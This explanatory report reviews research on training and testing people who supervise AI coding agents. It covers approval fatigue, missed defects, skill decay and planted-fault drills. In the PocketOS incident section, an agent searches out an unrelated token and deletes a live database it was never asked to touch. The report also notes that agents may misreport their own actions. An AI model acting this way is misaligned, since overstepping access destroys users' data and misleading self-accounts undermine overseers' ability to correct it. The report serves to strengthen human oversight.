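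For example, an agent might do 100 tasks and fail at 20. Ten of the tasks involved converting between time zones, and the agent failed at 6 of those and succeeded at 4. That pattern has a coverage of 30% (6/20) and an error ratio of 1.5 (6/4). An operator who remembers it can catch those 6 failures by being suspicious of only 10 tasks. The pattern "complicated tasks" might include 16 of the 20 failures but also 44 successes. Its coverage is 80%, but its error ratio is only 0.36, so an operator who distrusted every complicated task would be wrong almost three-quarters of the time.

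Stringham and colleagues considered a pattern of errors worth teaching if its error ratio was 0.5 or more, which means that the model fails at least one time in three. They found such patterns in both of their sets of questions. In a set of school maths problems, five types met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one type did, and it accounted for 11.2%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these lists are probably out of date.

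Poor descriptions may have contributed to the earlier failure. When Stringham and colleagues tested whether software could rediscover failure patterns they already knew, Mozannar's method scored at most 3.25 out of 5. Showing a language model the failed questions and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

They also questioned how Mozannar's team had measured success. People may learn to recognise when a model is likely to be wrong but be no more accurate, because they don't know the right answer themselves. Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 20 people but asked them whether they would use the AI for each question. Participants judged 20 questions, learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again.

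After the lesson, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average gain was 0.88 of a standard deviation (Cohen's d), which researchers usually call a large effect. But the results varied greatly by subject, and people got worse at four of them:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
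| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions that did not really fit the question. An operator who learns that an agent often mishandles database changes might similarly reject sound ones, or check everything else less carefully. A course would need to include tasks that look like a known failure but aren't, so operators can practise telling the two apart.

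The teaching may also account for only part of the overall gain. There was no untaught group, and people saw the same questions twice, so some may have predicted better because they had already thought about each question. Nearly all the subjects in which people improved appeared in the descriptions they had learned, which is some evidence that the teaching helped. However, accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the failure patterns, and it is hard to say how much of that rise came from the lesson.

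The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Those with graduate-level training in computer science gained 11 percentage points, compared with 20 for the others, so experienced developers may gain less from such lessons than other operators. But unlike the people in Mozannar's experiment, operators who correctly suspect that an agent is wrong can stop it and ask someone who can do the task, even if they can't do it themselves.

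## What do people miss when they supervise agents, and could training fix it?

People who supervise agents usually check the work, but often with checks that could not have revealed the fault. They also approve dangerous commands, especially after a long run of harmless ones. Practice on faulty output could plausibly improve these checks. It would probably do less to prevent dangerous approvals, and it can't help operators who lack the information, time or authority to step in.

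### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two its code had a silent defect that passed the automated checks, and in two it had a blatant defect that failed them. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

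One task was to add up gym members' bills from charges, refunds and cancellations. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

People found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. The blatant defects have no comparable rate, because a comment pointed out the problem and nobody could finish without a passing result. The study also doesn't report how often people needlessly changed correct code, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

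Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person's checking got. The 43 missed defects break down like this:

| Where the checking fell short | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Extra checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The person tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the person did not recognise it | 5 |
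| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, the person had done more than the minimum. In 34 of the 43, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. One participant ran some test cases and the automated checks, and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for.

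The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. People resolved 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a timetable task, where the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, far more than most operators meet, and people miss a larger share of defects when they are rare. On the other hand, mistakes in the code had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason.

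Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with agents, unlike programming skill, was not linked to how many defects people resolved. Employers therefore can't assume that staff will learn to check agents just by using them.

The closest thing to training in this study was showing participants, halfway through, how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checks as often as before, in about 91% of tasks, but recognised the defect in 54% of tasks instead of 31%, which is the kind of improvement a good course would aim for. But everyone saw their results, so practice with the tasks could explain the gain. Participants had also learned to expect trouble,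 and one said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

That alertness may not last. People resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only a hint. If the pattern is real, the effect of a frightening example in a training course could wear off after the first agent task that goes well.

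### Redoing the work, or skimming it

Some overseers redo the AI's work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had graded university work. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They knew they were there to oversee the AI, yet most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's.

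All four groups later called this inefficient. They proposed concentrating on answers where the AI seemed likely to go wrong, such as unusual answers and those with zero or full marks. But they were guessing, because they knew little about the AI's weaknesses. One participant also blamed the layout, which looked like any other pile of exams: "I reverted to old habits".

The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught, so they can't show that regrading works worse. With enough time it might well work better, since a person who decides on their own grade first is less likely to be swayed by the AI's. Still, a short briefing could have explained the role. It could also have listed the kinds of answer the AI tended to misgrade, if someone had identified them.

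Developers more often skim. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, several of whom judged an agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others glanced over the agent's summaries or trusted it on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

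Developers find it hard to keep reading everything, because an agent that fixes one thing may change other parts of the code, and they feel they have to review all of it again. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. A course that simply banned them would probably fail, but a course could instead teach when each one is unsafe. These findings come mainly from Microsoft, where 12 of the 17 participants and the researchers worked, and participants mostly gave their agents small tasks.

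### Approving by habit

People rarely refuse an agent's request for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of requests in March, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. Many users skip the requests. By August, 62% had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text commands that can do almost anything on a computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

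A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect operator will approve 99.9% of commands. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they will say no when they have something substantial to judge.

Users who turn on automatic approval may still be watching the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced Claude Code users use full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The data don't show whether experienced users catch more faults this way.

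In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published this result to argue for replacing most permission requests with its own product, an automated check. The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be an effect of time, because testers who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one may have been quicker to click from the start.

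Even so, tiredness can't explain most of the misses. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, before they had much chance to get tired. Some may not have cared, some may have clicked out of habit, and some may not have known the command was dangerous. Training could help mainly the last group. Showing testers the command again afterwards and asking whether it was safe would have revealed how large that group was.

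### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising today's agents makes people worse at supervising. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and its repeated requests for approval cause approval fatigue. Because most requests are harmless, people fall back on quick, automatic judgements. People who leave the thinking to the agent also get less practice at the work they are meant to judge, and may lose some of their skill.

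Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to judge and train agents. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour agents that write smooth, confident summaries, which are even easier to approve without thought. This could happen without anyone intending it. It is a hypothesis, though, and they offer no measurements of it in a working agent.

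There is better evidence that an agent's framing influences people. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the agent's preference was random, the agreement can't simply mean that both had spotted the better answer. But such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent may have done little harm.

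One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, whereas an agent acts and relies on the user to authorise its actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence so far is inconclusive. Experienced users interrupt agents more, but in the programming study, people who used agents a lot found no more defects than others.

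Another objection is that better explanations and displays will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust an agent too much. Better displays also can't give a tired person a break or supply expertise they lack.

The third objection is that better-behaved agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has built such agents, and that laws and company policies rely on oversight now. These are sound reasons to keep people involved for now, but they don't show that human oversight is effective.

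They propose six kinds of remedy, including training, but did not test any of them. The other five are adding deliberate pauses for thought, reducing the number of decisions, monitoring how well people oversee, limiting shifts, and making sure that overseers have the right expertise and incentives. They advise using several together, and point out that breaks and rotation still work when an operator's judgement has slipped.

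One form of training they suggest would teach people to notice when their attention is flagging. The programming study modestly supports this. People's confidence was almost the same whether they had caught a silent defect or missed it, but they rated the thoroughness of their checking at 4.1 out of 5 on average for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. An operator might therefore do better to ask what they actually checked than how sure they are.

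### Which failures training can reach

These failures have at least five causes, and only some of them lie in what the operator knows or can do.

| Cause | Example | What training could do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Approving code in an unfamiliar language | Teach facts about a tool quickly; a programming language takes much longer |
| Missing skill | Running a test that can't expose the defect | Probably a good deal, through practice on faulty work |
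| Exhausted attention | Approving a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones | Little; fewer requests and more breaks would help more |
| Missing information | Grading overseers who don't know where the AI is weak | Nothing, unless the information exists and operators can learn where to find it |
| Lack of time or authority | Checking 82 answers in 20 minutes | Nothing for the operator; the employer has to change the job |

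Lack of skill looks like the best target for training. For 33 of the 43 defects missed in the programming study, people ran a check that was too general, tested the wrong risk or misread the result. Operators could practise listing what could be wrong with a piece of work, designing a test for each problem that would give a different result if the problem were present, and interpreting the results. The workshop for French pupils was a simple version of this practice.

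But 33 is an upper limit, because somebody who reran the supplied example may have known a better test and not bothered to run it. An observer can't easily distinguish low skill from low effort or lack of time. An employer could tell them apart by giving operators the same faulty work again, with plenty of time and a warning that something is wrong. Anyone who then finds the fault didn't need a course in finding it. A course might help the rest, unless the work doesn't contain the information they need.

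Authority is easy to overlook because it seldom appears in experiments. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues used an agent that another team had set up, and could not choose its model. Teaching that developer about safe settings would achieve little. Motivation matters too. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight, including that the overseer wants to do it properly. A developer with a deadline may know exactly what to check and still skip it, hoping that the agent got it right.

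### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

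The trouble began before the agent started work, when Crane created an access token, a kind of password for software, so that PocketOS could manage its web addresses. The token was stored in a file that the agent could read. Crane says he did not know that the token could also delete databases. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane.

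A trained operator might have avoided this, but only with the right training. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which to pick. Even a narrower token might not have been enough, because the ones he lists mainly limit where a token works, not what it can do there. It would have been more useful to teach operators to assume that any token can do anything and to keep it where the agent can't find it. An operator can learn that in a minute, but it is one of many such rules and looks most important in hindsight.

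Better instructions would probably not have helped. The agent ran a destructive command that the user hadn't asked for, even though Crane had given it explicit safety rules and the rules it was working under already prohibited such commands.

The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with its login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token and found the one for web addresses in an unrelated file. This was the best moment to step in. An operator could have stopped the agent if they had been watching and had learned that an agent looking for passwords is a warning sign. But most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents, and few employers would pay someone to watch a routine job in a test system.

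Crane does not say whether Cursor then asked anyone to approve the command. If it had, the operator would have seen the word "volumeDelete" followed by a string of letters and numbers, with nothing to show whether the volume held test data or the live database. The operator could still have prevented the deletion by following a simple rule of refusing any deletion they had not asked for. But few of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command, so an operator might not have applied that rule on a Friday afternoon after dozens of harmless requests.

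Once the command had gone through, even a skilled operator could not have stopped the deletion. Railway's system deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation, and Crane says it took nine seconds. In *'I broke something'*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported that another agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

Crane then asked the agent for an explanation, and it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This may be true, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. Operators should learn to work out what happened from the logs.

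The backups seemed to have gone as well, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Training could have helped here, because an operator who had learned to keep a recent backup with a different company, and to practise restoring it, would have lost hours of data instead of months.

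Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and training could hardly have made that response faster. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware. It also changed its system so that deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the operator paying attention.

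## How long does the ability to check an agent's work last?

Nobody has measured how long operators stay able to check an agent's work. Studies of pilots suggest that the mental skills involved can fade within months unless people use them, and the operator of a reliable agent has few chances to do so. So a single course, or one a year, is unlikely to be enough on its own.

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why automation makes it worse. A machine takes over the ordinary work that kept people in practice and leaves them to handle whatever it can't. Suppose a developer used to write database migrations every week and could spot a bad one because they had made most of the mistakes themselves. After a year of handing migrations to an agent, they have to judge its work with skills they have stopped practicing.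 Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening to people who supervise agents.

### What pilots forget

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

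Airline pilots fly all the time, but computers now do much of the work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator without the automation. Only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off. Even so, when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left their assigned course only once in 48 attempts. They missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, by an average of 732 feet.

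When the pilots also had to navigate without the flight computer, which none of them practised, they had more trouble and missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. They also had trouble recognising failed instruments after the researchers secretly switched off the system that normally reports failures. Checking an agent's work is much more like these tasks than handling the controls.

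The experiment can't prove that the pilots had lost skill, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had flown without automation. But it suggests that supervising a machine can maintain some skills if the person pays attention. With the autopilot on, pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the steering display. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on the mental tasks. An operator who works out what an agent should do next may likewise stay in better practice than one who waits for it to finish.

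### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence that skills decline after people start using AI comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The centres used AI on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within about three months (confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 points). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

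The fall may not mean that the doctors had become less skilled. The measure counts patients in whom a doctor found an adenoma, and nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find. The centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies after the AI arrived, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more people from the waiting list. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacked data on how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find.

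Even with the AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully both with and without the AI.

Two other studies found no clear decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at one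 Japanese centre for three years and found no decline in detection when they worked without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study team included developers of the AI.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose an ability, so they may just have searched less hard. An employer would need to provide practice if people had lost skill, but a clear signal that the automated check is off might be enough if they were only making less effort.

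### Skills that never form

Working with AI may stop operators from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

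The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill an operator needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four who handed it all the coding averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, nearly as high as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn.

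The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment measured learning rather than the loss of skill over time. It also used a chat assistant instead of an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect an agent to reduce learning even more, because people spend less time working out what to ask. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes a similar result from school mathematics. Students who practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam than those who practised without one, while a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. An employer that introduces a new tool could have operators use it themselves for a few tasks before they let an agent use it.

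### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

An employer can pay for practice, but the incentive to do so shrinks as automated checks improve. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In it, an organisation reviews work such as software changes with the help of an automated checker. Reviewers can draw on basic evidence that anyone could use, their own trained skill, and the checker. The model adds these together to give the square of d′, the measure of how well people tell faulty work from sound work:

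d′² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

The illustration sets basic evidence at 0.25 and assumes reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work. With a weak checker worth 2.25, raising human skill from 1 to 2 increases the detection rate from about 59% to 68%. With a strong checker worth 16, the same improvement raises it only from 99.4% to 99.6%. Practice still slows the work just as much, because people work more slowly than the machine, so the organisation provides less of it. Skill then fades faster than practice and training replace it, until it settles at a lower level.

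Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill | Detection rate, checker working | Detection rate when it first fails | Detection rate ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

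These figures come from a model, not from real workplaces. In the model, the organisation with the strong checker catches almost every error until the checker fails, and then misses nearly four in five. This happens even though it bears the full consequences of every error and expects its reviewers to lose skill. It regains most of its lost ability to catch errors within ten periods because it starts retraining at once.

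The strong checker is still the better choice on average. Over a long run of working and failed periods, an organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for one with the weak checker. But this comparison assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works. A change to a system could disable the checker and introduce faults at the same time, so the worst errors might occur when people are least able to catch them.

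The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools produce findings that only an expert can interpret, and an organisation that uses them has more reason to keep its experts in practice. Reviewers can also apply a stricter standard while the checker is down. If they wrongly reject 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the strong checker catches 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 21.5%. An organisation that can safely pause work until the checker is back may need little human skill in reserve.

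If the work can't wait, people need enough skill to last until retraining takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails begins to help four periods later. The organisation needs a skill level of 1 at the moment of failure and for the next three periods. Reviewers who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. To still have 1 after three periods of loss, they must start with:

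1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

They therefore need 37% more skill than the work demands. This example uses an invented loss rate and period length. The reserve can be smaller if checking by hand during the failure helps people regain skill, or if qualified help arrives sooner.

### Jobs that require recent practice

Nuclear power and aviation don't rely on training alone. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for both:

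| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter (56 or 60 hours) | Three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the past 90 days |
| After falling short | 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming | No airline flying until they meet the minimum |
| Related tests and exercises | A yearly operating test, and yearly practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where needed | None in the 90-day rule itself |

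The reactor rules are a better model for overseeing agents than the pilots' rule. Reactor operators have to stay familiar with normal conditions and also practise emergencies they may never face at work. The pilots' rule mostly maintains the ability to take off and land, which relies heavily on the hand-eye skills that seem to last longest. A pilot could satisfy the rule and still spend most of each flight watching the autopilot.

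Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters more than long experience. In a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, which Gan and Gan cite, recent flying was a better predictor of how well pilots flew a manual approach than total flying experience. The comparison was observational, so pilots who flew more often may have differed in other ways.

Encouraging practice is not enough if nobody checks whether it happens. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), concerned about a rise in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA could not easily determine how often pilots were flying by hand. The FAA also had no process to ensure that pilots trained to monitor automation could still fly well without it. An employer that tells operators to "stay hands-on"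 but keeps only course certificates would have the same trouble knowing whether they practise and keep their skills.

### Yearly courses and changing agents

If operators lost 10% of their checking skill each month and got no useful practice between courses, they would have to finish a yearly course with about 3.5 times the skill they need (1/0.9¹²) to still have enough at the end of the year. With a course every three months, they would need to finish with only 1.37 times the required skill. If they lost 2% a month, 1.27 times would be enough even with a yearly course.

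Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for people who oversee agents. Usage data from AI companies can't answer this, because they show much more clearly how people use existing skills than whether people are building new ones, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out. To find out, an employer would have to test its operators several months after a course, without their usual automated checks.

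Warnings can lose their force even if operators remember them. In Trattner's model, people combine what they were told about an AI's reliability with what they have seen since:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + outputs that proved right) / (κ + outputs seen)

Here κ is the number of outputs that the original statement is worth. Say a course teaches operators that an agent gets 90% of tasks right, and they give that figure as much weight as 20 tasks of their own (κ = 20). If the next 80 tasks are all right, their estimate rises to (18 + 80)/100, or 98%, and the model predicts that they will check less. Operators who miss faults may count faulty tasks as successes, so their estimate could rise even if the agent gets no more than 90% right. Trattner has simulated this model but not tested it on people.

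Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the reactor rules. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without automated help, take regular tests without it, and work under supervision if they fell below the minimum. For an operator, that could mean reviewing a few of the agent's tasks each week before seeing any test results or the agent's own summary. The tasks could be simulated, since simulation with deliberate practice has taught other skills well. If the agent rarely makes serious mistakes, the tasks would need planted faults.

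Lessons about an agent's particular mistakes also go out of date when the agent changes, even if operators remember them. If the new version makes fewer mistakes overall, operators get less practice at catching them. A yearly course could leave operators working with an unfamiliar agent for most of a year, so employers should also retrain them whenever the agent changes substantially.

The aviation rule deals with a similar problem by counting only landings in the type of aircraft the pilot will fly. An employer could likewise require operators to complete a few supervised tasks with a new version of an agent, some with planted faults, before they approve its actions on live systems without supervision. Small updates may be too frequent to repeat this for each one, so the requirement would have to apply only to changes that affect what the agent can do or how it tends to fail.

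## How should operator training be tested?

The best practical test is to plant faults in agents' work, then compare trained and untrained operators on both the faults they catch and the sound work they wrongly stop. Nobody appears to have done this with agent operators, but researchers have done something similar with radiologists.

### Why the usual measures mislead

Employers already hold records of completed training, but these show only that people attended. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine an auditor ticking a box to confirm that the overseer "has received adequate training". Every operator could pass this check even if none of them could spot a fault. As an alternative, the paper describes watching people oversee a system for a set time and recording whether they detect and override bad outputs.

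A quiz is a slightly better test, because it measures what Kirkpatrick called learning. But an operator can know which command deletes a database and still approve it while thinking about something else. People taking a quiz also know there is something to look for, a cue that an ordinary approval request doesn't give them.

Operators' confidence is a poor measure of whether training has worked. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people were usually confident when they missed silent defects. In the team's smaller, earlier study, 12 people accepted plausible output without checking it thoroughly and recognised this only in retrospect. Asking operators how much they trust the agent is also inadequate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* concludes that trust ratings don't show whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

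Incident counts come closest to measuring what an employer cares about. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), defines effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". But serious incidents are rare. If one task in 10,000 ends in a serious incident and training halves that rate, a trial would need about 470,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Counts also depend on whether people admit to incidents, so a course that teaches operators to report faults could make the record look worse.

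### Planting a fault safely

Planting faults to see whether they are caught is an old idea. Software developers have done it since the 1970s to check their tests, and airports add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage to check their screeners. In automated driving, BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines fault injection partly as a way to observe how the safety driver responds. *Human review*, by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that people who review AI decisions provide meaningful input.

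*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed plan. A reliance drill deliberately makes a real AI system worse, to test whether a person follows its advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The person passes by spotting and rejecting the mistake. A failed drill doesn't prove that the person relied too much on the AI, because they might have made the same mistake without it. This doesn't matter to an employer that only wants to know whether operators miss the AI's mistakes.

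Test designers have to invent the faults, and they can easily make them too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with 100 planted errors. The first set of errors was so basic that ordinary AI models caught nearly all of them. Making a good error often meant deleting text, so that a reviewer had to notice something was missing. A similar fault for operators to catch might be a database migration with no backup step.

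The size of the fault matters just as much. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. An employer could get almost any detection rate by choosing easier or harder faults, so a rate of 70% is informative only when compared with another rate on the same faults. For this reason, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which tested whether AI auditors help researchers find errors in an agent-written paper, gave every participant the same paper with the same inserted errors.

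People also have to agree on what counts as a fault. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that users' standards of correctness were subjective and changed as they worked. Before the test, at least two experienced people should therefore confirm that each planted fault is a fault and that the actions around it are correct.

The planted fault must do no damage if the operator misses it. Hunter and colleagues show that a short instruction can make a chatbot give a convincing wrong answer to a medical question. Giving such an instruction to an agent with real tools would be reckless, since the agent might carry out the mistake. Altering what the operator sees is safer. The software could show a false request in place of the real one, run nothing regardless of the operator's answer, and then restore the real request. When the test involves finished work, the software could block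 the faulty copy from going live.

### Secrecy, consent and trust

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) shows how planted cases can be used in a job where mistakes can be fatal. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the daily work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They gave each case a fictitious name and a matching history, and blocked it from producing an official report. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal result. All 14 had agreed in writing to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case.

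Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single announced session. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the radiologists had missed 30% of the same cancers in their ordinary work. They also wrongly flagged 27% of healthy patients, compared with 20% in ordinary work, though chance could explain that difference.

Unlike in their ordinary work, the radiologists knew the session was a test, and half the cases showed cancer instead of about 1%. Either difference could have made them more alert. An announced exam full of faulty agent output has both features, so operators who take one at the end of a course will probably do better on it than at work.

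Operators should therefore agree in advance to planted faults, without knowing when they will appear. The faults also have to stay rare. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting them in about one of every thousand emails that an AI system drafts for doctors. At that rate, an operator who handles 2,000 requests a month would meet two planted faults a month and need ten months to meet 20. Planting them in 1% of requests would shorten this to one month, but would make faults more common than they really are. Evans and colleagues accepted a similar compromise, since the cases they added raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%.

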